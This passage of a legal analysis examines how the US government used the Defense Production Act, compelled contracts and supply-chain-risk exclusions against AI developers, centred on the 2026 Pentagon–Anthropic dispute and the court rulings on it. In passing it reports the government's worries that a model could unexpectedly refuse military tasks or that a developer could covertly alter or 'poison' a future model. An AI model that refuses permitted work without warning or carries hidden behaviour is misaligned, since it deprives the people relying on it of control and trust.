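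Courts have also been lenient about government demands for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's demand that salt producers file special reports on how they were complying with an earlier order. The Court asked whether the inquiry was within the agency's authority, whether the demand was too indefinite, and whether the information was reasonably relevant. The January 2024 survey would probably have passed that test. The proposed rule was more vulnerable, since BIS set no date for finishing its study and no firm limit on what it could ask.

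### Compelled speech

A developer could also have invoked the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court for the western states gave this argument some support. In August, the court held that California probably could not require online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children, because this forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. In September, a week before BIS published its proposed rule, the court ruled against parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

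In the mandate's favor, companies routinely report facts to the government, for instance on their tax returns. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, stressing that the information would go to an agency, not the public. The AI reports would also have been confidential. But California's reports on harm to children were confidential too, so confidentiality alone might not have saved the mandate.

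The outcome of a challenge would probably have depended on what BIS asked developers to report. The location of a computing cluster and the number of operations in a training run are plain facts, and the results of tests a company has already run are mostly factual too. A developer would have had a stronger case if BIS had asked how dangerous it believed its model to be, and the proposed rule's catch-all category of safety information was broad enough to include such a question.

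### Major questions and deference to agencies

The major questions doctrine was a weak basis for challenging a mere duty to report. In its 2026 ruling against President Trump's tariffs, the Supreme Court held him to the limits of an emergency statute, but those tariffs taxed a large share of the country's imports, while quarterly reports would have required some staff time at a few rich companies.

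The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* was a greater risk for BIS. It ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so BIS would have had to persuade a judge that its reading of "industry studies" was the best one. But the Court left room for statutes that expressly give officials discretion, such as section 705.

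### Why no court ruled

Nobody had sued when the Institute for Law & AI wrote its analysis, and no court ruled on the mandate before it ended. The companies with the clearest right to sue were the few that had received the January 2024 survey, and they had little to gain from a lawsuit. Answering was little burden, and several of them had promised in July 2023 to share information about their models' dangers. A trade group could have sued on a member's behalf, but only if that member was subject to the mandate and willing to support a lawsuit.

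Opponents had no better chance of challenging the proposed rule in court, because courts generally review a rule only after the agency makes it final, and BIS never did. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the same month Mehra's paper appeared, so there was nothing left to challenge.

The limits of section 705 therefore remain uncertain. A president who sent frontier developers another one-time survey would have a fairly good chance of winning in court. A permanent reporting system would be harder to defend, especially if it covered dangers with no obvious link to defense supply. In 2024, a developer that thought the mandate unlawful had no precedent to rely on, and if it refused to answer and a court upheld the mandate, the executive responsible could have faced prosecution.

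### Expiry and renewal

BIS can use section 705 only while the DPA is in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections exempt from the act's expiry date, and section 705 is not one of them. The exempt sections include those on voluntary agreements between companies and on the review of foreign investment.

If the DPA lapses, a president may still be able to replicate parts of it by executive order. Congress let the act expire in September 1990, and according to Mehra, Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions during the Gulf War. But such an order needs a legal basis other than the DPA, and an agency might struggle to find one for demanding information from a whole industry.

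Congress has recently extended the act for short periods. In November 2025, it ended that year's lapse by extending the act to January 30, 2026. The annual defense policy law then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress prevented another lapse by including the next extension in a stopgap spending bill. The bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on September 2, 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The DPA provision, printed in the Congressional Record, changes only the expiry date, so it extended the act's powers for about ten weeks without altering them.

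Congress's renewal of the DPA gives little support to the government's case that the mandate was lawful. Courts sometimes treat renewal as a sign that Congress accepts how officials have been using a statute, but testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025) noted that some past reauthorizations changed little or nothing in the DPA and served mainly to extend it. A new expiration date in a large spending law is very weak evidence that Congress approved of a reporting duty for AI developers, particularly when the president had already ended that duty.

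By early December 2026, Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal. The DPA Modernization Act, the House bill, would extend the law to 2031 and put more emphasis on public health events in its definition of national defense. That change might give a future survey on biological risks a firmer basis. The Congressional Research Service found that the bill had no Senate companion as of August. In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio had proposed adding the bill to the annual defense policy act through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

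On December 7, four days before the deadline, Senate leaders were preparing a year-end package that might include the defense policy bill, but it was unclear whether the House would pass it (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft dated December 8, would extend government funding to March 19, 2027. Extending funding would not by itself keep section 705 in force, because the September law wrote the DPA's December 11 expiry separately into the act.

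## Compelled contracts under Title I of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the DPA, the basis for the 2023 mandate, lets the government demand information from companies, while Title I lets it tell them which customers to serve and in what order. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its model Claude without restrictions. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided how much control Title I gives the government over an AI company's business.

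### Priority, acceptance and allocation

All three Title I powers come from one sentence in section 101(a) of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Priority in contracts and orders*.

Under the priority power, the president can require a company to perform a defense contract before any other. A cloud provider with too few chips for all its customers would then have to serve the Pentagon first.

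The acceptance power lets the president require any person "capable of their performance" to accept defense contracts. Congress granted it "for the purpose of assuring such priority", so a company could argue that it only stops suppliers from avoiding the priority requirement by refusing orders. On that reading, the government could not use it to push a company into a new line of business. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, concludes that the law clearly requires companies to put existing defense contracts first, but that it is less clear whether they must accept new ones, especially for products they don't normally make.

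The allocation power is the broadest and does not depend on a contract. The president may decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what terms, to the extent the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Congress added "services" in 1991. Without it, the government would have much more trouble applying the power to a model like Claude, which most customers use over a network and never possess.

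The priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a company to do a job but could not order a particular engineer to stay and do it. The president also cannot control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the defense need cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the text requires them only for controls on civilian distribution. The requirement might protect AI developers if a president tried to ration chips among them. It would do little for a developer that objected to the military's own use of its model, because an order about that use would not control distribution in the civilian market.

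### How a rated order works

The government normally exercises the priority and acceptance powers through rated orders, which are purchase orders with a legal ranking. BIS administers the system, and the Commerce Department has authorized the Pentagon and a few other agencies to place rated orders themselves. By Baker's count, the Pentagon rates about 300,000 contracts a year, so rated orders are routine for many defense suppliers.

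Rated orders are either DO or DX. A DO order takes precedence over every unrated order, and a DX order takes precedence over both. The Pentagon keeps DX for the most urgent programs, and the secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve that rating.

If the Pentagon ordered more Claude capacity under Title I, the Code of Federal Regulations would require the order to include a rating with a program code (DO-A7, for example, marks defense electronics and communications), a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature, and a statement that this was a rated order certified for national defense use. Anthropic would have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. The government can shorten this to 12 hours if a disaster is imminent, or six hours if one has already happened.

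If Anthropic accepted, it would have to delay commercial work where necessary to deliver on time. It would also have to pass the rating on to its suppliers. A cloud company that provided the computing power would receive a rated order and might have to delay work for its other customers. Baker reads section 707 of the act as protecting both companies from breach-of-contract claims by customers whose work they delayed.

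The grounds for refusal are in section 700.13 of the regulations. A company must reject an order it cannot fill by the required date, but it also has to offer the earliest date it can meet. It may choose to reject an order if:

- the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
- it does not supply the item or perform the service;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
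- the buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item itself;
- filling the order would violate another Commerce order under the DPA or related laws.

A frontier developer could use several of these grounds. The own-use ground would cover a model that the company uses internally and has never sold. If the developer sells access to its models but keeps the weights, an order for the weights would probably be an order for an item not supplied.

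However, all the optional grounds for refusing an order apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Pentagon can place a rated order, but it needs Commerce or the president to take away a company's right to refuse on those grounds. It also needs one of them to allocate most industrial goods and services, because Commerce has delegated to other agencies only the authority to assign priority ratings. Hegseth could have sent Anthropic an ordinary rated order on his own, but anything more would have needed support from elsewhere in the administration.

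The U.S. Code's *Penalties* sets the same maximum penalty for willfully disobeying a Title I order as for ignoring a section 705 survey, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction, which would matter far more than the fine to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Use in Korea and in the pandemic

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the government rationed aluminum, copper and other critical materials between military and civilian production during the Korean War. Congress largely ended allocation in the civilian market in 1953.

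Officials have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker found only one apparent exception, the designation of commercial aircraft for a reserve fleet that the military can call on. The Institute for Law & AI writes that nobody has used allocation since the end of the Cold War. Both leave out a rule that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued in April 2020, which allocated certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves to domestic use and barred their export without FEMA's approval. That rule only kept existing goods in the country and did not require manufacturers to change their products.

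Baker suspects that the power's breadth discourages presidents from using it, and describes its wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Lack of preparation may be another reason. Only the Defense and Commerce departments had a process for allocating goods when the pandemic began, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a policy research group.

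The government used the priority power much more freely against COVID-19. FEMA and the health department required companies to produce masks and ventilators on a government timetable. In the second half of 2020, the Trump administration prioritized contracts 18 times to direct raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration later used priority ratings to help Merck manufacture Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

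During the pandemic, a few companies did make things they had never made before. General Motors and Ford, for example, helped produce ventilators, but in partnership with companies that already made them. Baker writes that officials and companies seem to have settled such questions case by case. They therefore left no clear precedent on whether the government can force a company to make something new.

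### The February 2026 ultimatum

In its contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon originally accepted limits on how the military could use Claude. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that required all the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic was willing to adjust its usage policy but refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

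On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the Pentagon, with the department's top lawyer and head of acquisition present. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Hegseth told Amodei that if Anthropic did not agree, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the DPA. ARY News' *US Defense Dept gives Anthropic Friday deadline to drop AI curbs* reported that the deadline was 5:01 p.m. that Friday.

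None of these reports specified which title of the act the threat relied on. But Title III provides funding and section 705 covers information, so a threat to force a company to supply its product points to Title I. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, interpreted the threat the same way. Hegseth's deadline did not come from the regulations. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a DX order when the ultimatum expired, the company would ordinarily have had until March 13 to reply.

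Hegseth's main point to Amodei was that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. He also raised a claim that Anthropic, in a conversation with its defense software partner Palantir, had questioned the use of Claude in the US raid against Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied the claim. In the litigation that followed, according to Lawfare, the government also said that it had come to distrust Anthropic and that undisclosed guardrails in the model could endanger troops and civilians.

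In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) rejected the demand on February 26. He argued that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was partly technical. He accepted that they might one day be vital to national defense, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve their reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

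The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed most sharply about conduct that is legal but that Anthropic considered wrong or unsafe. An "any lawful use" clause would not authorize illegal surveillance, and Amodei conceded that some of the surveillance he objected to might be lawful. The Pentagon thought elected officials and the law should set the limits, while Anthropic claimed a supplier's ordinary right to decide what it sells. Rozenshtein thought Congress should have settled the matter by writing rules for military AI.

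The government's worry about hidden guardrails deserves serious attention, since a model that unexpectedly refused a task could endanger a soldier. But it was a poor argument against the two restrictions, which Anthropic had disclosed. Amodei also wrote that, to the company's knowledge, they had not held back the military's adoption or use of its models.

The Pentagon did not invoke Title I when the deadline passed. A few hours earlier, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) still described the DPA only as a threat. The government instead excluded Anthropic through measures including a supply-chain designation, which a federal appeals court upheld in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A federal district judge had temporarily blocked the measures in March. That order, Lin (2026),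 lists a presidential directive, a directive from Hegseth and the designation, but no DPA order. In August, the Congressional Research Service's review of recent DPA use listed the administration's actions on minerals and energy but none on AI. The government does not normally publish rated orders, but Anthropic challenged the other measures in court and would have had good reason to challenge a rated order too.

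### Three possible demands

Whether Title I would have supported an order to Anthropic depends on what the order demanded. Rozenshtein's analysis, published the day after the meeting, covers three possibilities.

The government could have demanded faster access, meaning the same service as other customers but ahead of them in the queue. Rozenshtein considers this authority well established, and the Pentagon already uses it to buy software and IT services. Anthropic sold Claude to the military and was willing to continue, so it would have had almost no grounds to refuse. But faster access would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the restrictions would still have applied.

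A demand for the same model without the usage restrictions was probably closest to the actual dispute. The government could have argued that it was asking for an existing product on different terms, since the model and its weights would stay the same. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of the service and that it offered no customer a Claude without them.

The regulations let a supplier turn away a buyer that will not accept its regularly established terms. This gives Anthropic some defense, which Amodei's statement that the Pentagon's contracts had never included the two disputed uses would have supported. But Commerce could have directed Anthropic to accept the order anyway. The government could also have relied on the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein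 quotes, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

That advantage is smaller than it appears from the wording. Officials have used allocation mainly to decide who gets scarce goods, and the Pentagon already had Claude. A judge might doubt that the power to distribute a service includes the power to rewrite the supplier's terms for an existing customer. The major questions doctrine would be another reason for caution, although, as Rozenshtein points out, the DPA clearly authorizes some compulsion.

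Removing contract terms does not change how a developer has trained a model to behave. If Claude refused to help select targets, a new contract would not make it comply, and the government might have to demand further training. Rozenshtein considers a demand for retraining much closer to an order for a new product. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress had meant to require this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

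The government would still have had some arguments. The DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, which could cover retraining. Amodei also said in his statement that Anthropic had provided custom models to national security customers, which would make it hard for the company to claim that it does not perform customization. Anthropic could answer that it had never sold the particular customization the Pentagon wanted.

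Forced retraining would also have raised a First Amendment problem. If a developer's choices about how its model behaves count as editorial decisions, an order to reverse them might compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. Rozenshtein also compares retraining with the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government's position would be stronger here because the DPA, unlike the law used against Apple, expressly grants a power to compel.

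News reports differed on which demand the Pentagon had in mind. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a Pentagon threat to use the software even if the company did not agree, which suggests it wanted the same model without restrictions. A senior defense official told Axios that the Pentagon wanted to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. If the official meant this literally, the Pentagon was threatening to make the demand with the weakest legal basis.

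### Could the threat work without an order?

Baker wrote in 2021 that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" for the government to get a result through consultation. Baker cited the Biden administration's work on vaccines, in which officials announced early that they would use the DPA, discussed their needs with industry, and got most of what they wanted without invoking the allocation power.

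Rozenshtein applied the idea to the ultimatum, arguing that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change behavior. The next day, Amodei wrote that the threats "do not change our position". By the deadline, the threat of Title I had failed to make Anthropic drop its two restrictions.

The DPA helped the vaccine makers and the Biden administration reach a shared goal faster. Anthropic, by contrast, would have had to abandon two public commitments that it presented as matters of conscience. It also had a reasonable legal option if an order came. Bullock expected the company to comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The chance of blocking an order that quickly weakened the threat.

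Hegseth also weakened the threat by combining it with another. Amodei called the two "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. A company might well fear both, as officials could carry out whichever was easier. But government lawyers would have struggled to defend a Title I order for a product that the defense secretary was calling a danger to the supply chain.

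Before the meeting, compulsion might have seemed the more believable threat. Claude was then the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, and one defense official told Axios, "we need them and we need them now". Cutting Anthropic off would hurt the Pentagon, whereas a DPA order would keep the model available. The government still cut Anthropic off, so how much officials need a product does not reliably predict which power they will use against its maker.

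The threat may have had more effect on other companies, but the evidence is thin. Rozenshtein notes that other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work. Hegseth's ultimatum came later, so it cannot explain their decisions. Any company that gave way afterward had also seen the government try to exclude Anthropic, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the threat or the attempted exclusion had persuaded it. Anthropic's court complaint alleges that Pentagon officials confirmed to the press that the meeting was meant to "intimidate Anthropic" and not to reach a resolution, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*.

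Because the government never issued a Title I order, it avoided a ruling that might have narrowed the power. A future defense secretary can make the same threat under the same legal uncertainty. The threat did draw political opposition. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the DPA against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" supporting it. The consensus held in the House committee, which voted unanimously in April to renew the act. But a dispute over contract terms would not by itself meet the bill's condition of a declared emergency or disaster.

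### From reporting to compulsion

The 2023 mandate required developers to report facts about work they had chosen to do. A company could comply without changing how it trained its model, which customers it sold to, or what restrictions it kept. A Title I order could change the customers and the restrictions, though perhaps not the training. Rozenshtein calls the power Hegseth threatened to use "orders of magnitude more coercive" than the reporting duty, which Republicans had criticized as overreach.

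Biden's order made the later threat slightly easier to defend. Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all, since the government had already used it to question AI developers. But no court had approved that use, and the power to ask how a model works does not imply the power to require changes to it. Judges have also tolerated demands for information much more readily than Baker or Rozenshtein expects them to tolerate an order to make a new product.

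The reports could have helped the government compel AI developers. Title I lets the president impose contracts on companies he finds capable of performing them, and knowing every developer's training plans and computing clusters would have made that finding easier. The government would also have known whose chips to claim in a crisis. The Pentagon did not need this help with Anthropic, because it was already a customer.

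A president could also try to use Title I to hold back AI development. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways. BIS could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or the government could order companies that failed those conditions to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The Institute considered both unlikely because recent administrations had been reluctant to use Title I fully. To ration chips in the civilian market, the president would also have to make the findings on scarcity and defense needs that the statute requires, and a company could challenge those findings in court.

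## Exclusion from defense supply chains

A government that cannot make a developer sell on its terms can still put pressure on the developer's customers. The Pentagon buys from thousands of companies that rely on other companies' software. If it bars a product from their defense work, the product's maker loses sales to those companies. Some contractors may also drop the product altogether to avoid keeping separate tools for military and other work.

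Two statutes let the defense secretary exclude a company from defense supply chains without the usual proceedings for barring a contractor. Hegseth used both against Anthropic in March 2026, days after the company rejected his ultimatum. In August a federal court in California threw out his use of the older statute, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the newer one.

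### What the statutes require

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, which are computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The secretary may do this only because of a "supply chain risk", which the statute defines as the danger that an adversary may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an "unwanted function" to it or otherwise subvert it.

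The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the exclusion procedure. The secretary must consult procurement officials, then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 does not require anyone to warn the company first.

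The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the head of any federal agency a similar power that extends well beyond national security systems. It defines the risk as coming from "any person", not just an adversary, and its catch-all verb is "manipulate" instead of "subvert". An agency head must normally give the company notice and 30 days to respond before deciding, but can act first and give notice later if national security urgently requires it. The company has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Only that court can hear such a petition, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

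### The announcement and the paperwork

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, before Hegseth's deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

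Within hours, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration later sent the company stop-work orders.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the legal justification afterward, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He also cited the company's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think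 we are very close here."

### Which contractors had to stop

Contractors had good reason to be confused about what the government had banned. Hegseth's post barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a single Pentagon contract from renting Anthropic the computers it needed to run Claude. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized the order, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

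Section 3252 covers much less. It applies to technology that the Pentagon buys for a national security system, and to equipment that a contract requires a contractor to use, directly or to a significant extent. Equipment incidental to the contract is exempt. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work. It said they could even use Claude to write software for a national security system, as long as they used it under a general license and Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

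In a March 5 memorandum, the Pentagon's chief information officer had given broader instructions. Pentagon offices were to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days and write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies. A cautious contractor would have followed the memorandum, whatever government lawyers later said in court.

### The first rulings

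Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude by ordinary, lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

On April 8, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered Anthropic's case. In the order, quoted by MeriTalk, the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The panel agreed to hear the case quickly. In the meantime, contractors could not use Claude on defense contracts, but the California injunction still allowed Anthropic to do business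 with the rest of the federal government.

### The August judgment for Anthropic

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. Much of the judgment concerns how Claude works once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the military's prompts and cannot change or shut off a deployed model. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

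By then the government had dropped its warning about interference during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could try something similar, and that only the government's distrust set Anthropic apart. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

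The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth did not discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress, and Michael had written the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also found a due process violation, because Anthropic had no chance to correct the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology before the government acted.

Her free speech finding, that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them in public, was the most damaging to the government. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance. It raised no concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

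Lin did reject one major argument, that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to issue it.

### The September ruling for the government

On September 25, 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

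Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority held that a person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company's lack of a remote off switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic influences each new version through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas was especially concerned about military operations failing because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as Defense News quoted him.

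The majority also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, considered the company's reply, and refused on June 3 to change its decision. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

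Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deceit because it appears in the statute alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress had not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

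Henderson's reading gives the act a clearer limit. Every frontier developer shapes its models through training, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If ordinary training can count as manipulation, the definition leaves out very few AI companies, and a developer's main protection is the secretary's judgment about what national security requires. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

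Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop every defense contractor from using Claude, including those whose work has nothing to do with surveillance or weapons.

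### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the statutes. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary that might subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether any person might manipulate a product. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

The same First Amendment applied in both courts, so the wording of the statutes cannot explain their disagreement over free speech. The judges disagreed partly because they were reviewing different government actions. Lin considered the designation together with Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts and the attempted boycott, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act. The evidence on motive was also mixed. Michael's memorandum complained openly about Anthropic's public statements, but the company had campaigned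 for AI safety for years, and the government punished it only after it refused the contract term.

The motive for exclusion also affects how well it works as a threat. If the D.C. Circuit is right, Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting "all lawful uses", and other developers know how to avoid one too. But the government had said in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that agreeing to the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have prevented the designation. A developer that believes this has much less reason to accept such terms.

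### What exclusion cost

Neither court put a figure on Anthropic's losses. The clearest example in the California record is a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract, which switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work was unrelated to defense. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

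Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. The government did not rebut the estimate. The Pentagon's main direct agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the projected loss would have come from other customers.

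The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. But the designation under the 2018 act remained in force throughout those months, so the growth suggests that exclusion from defense work alone was not crippling. The designation could still do more damage if contractors go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

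### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case, since it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, and a rehearing might not change the result. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 act remains in effect.

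### A fast tool with limited reach

Exclusion cannot force a company to build, retrain or hand over a model. Anthropic kept both its restrictions, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An excluded company can also keep selling its product to everyone else, whereas the export order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

A major advantage of exclusion is speed. Hegseth went from a threat to a public ban in three days and to a formal designation in seven. Anthropic waited 27 days from the announcement for its first relief in court, and it has had no relief from the designation under the 2018 act. The pressure on a company depends on how much of its business involves defense contractors. A developer that sells mainly to consumers faces less pressure, although it may still need a cloud provider that works for the Pentagon.

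Exclusion also deprives the government of the product. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new model Mythos, and that White House officials were discussing further collaboration with the company. A supplier with a uniquely useful model can reasonably doubt that officials will exclude it permanently.

Between 2023 and 2025, an American developer had little reason to expect such a designation. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older statute described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 act had always included the broad words "any person", but nobody had used them against a company like Anthropic. Even after Hegseth's announcement, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation "a show of force that will not stick". They were right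 about the boycott and, so far, about section 3252, but they wrote the day before Hegseth formally invoked the 2018 act.

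## Export controls on AI models

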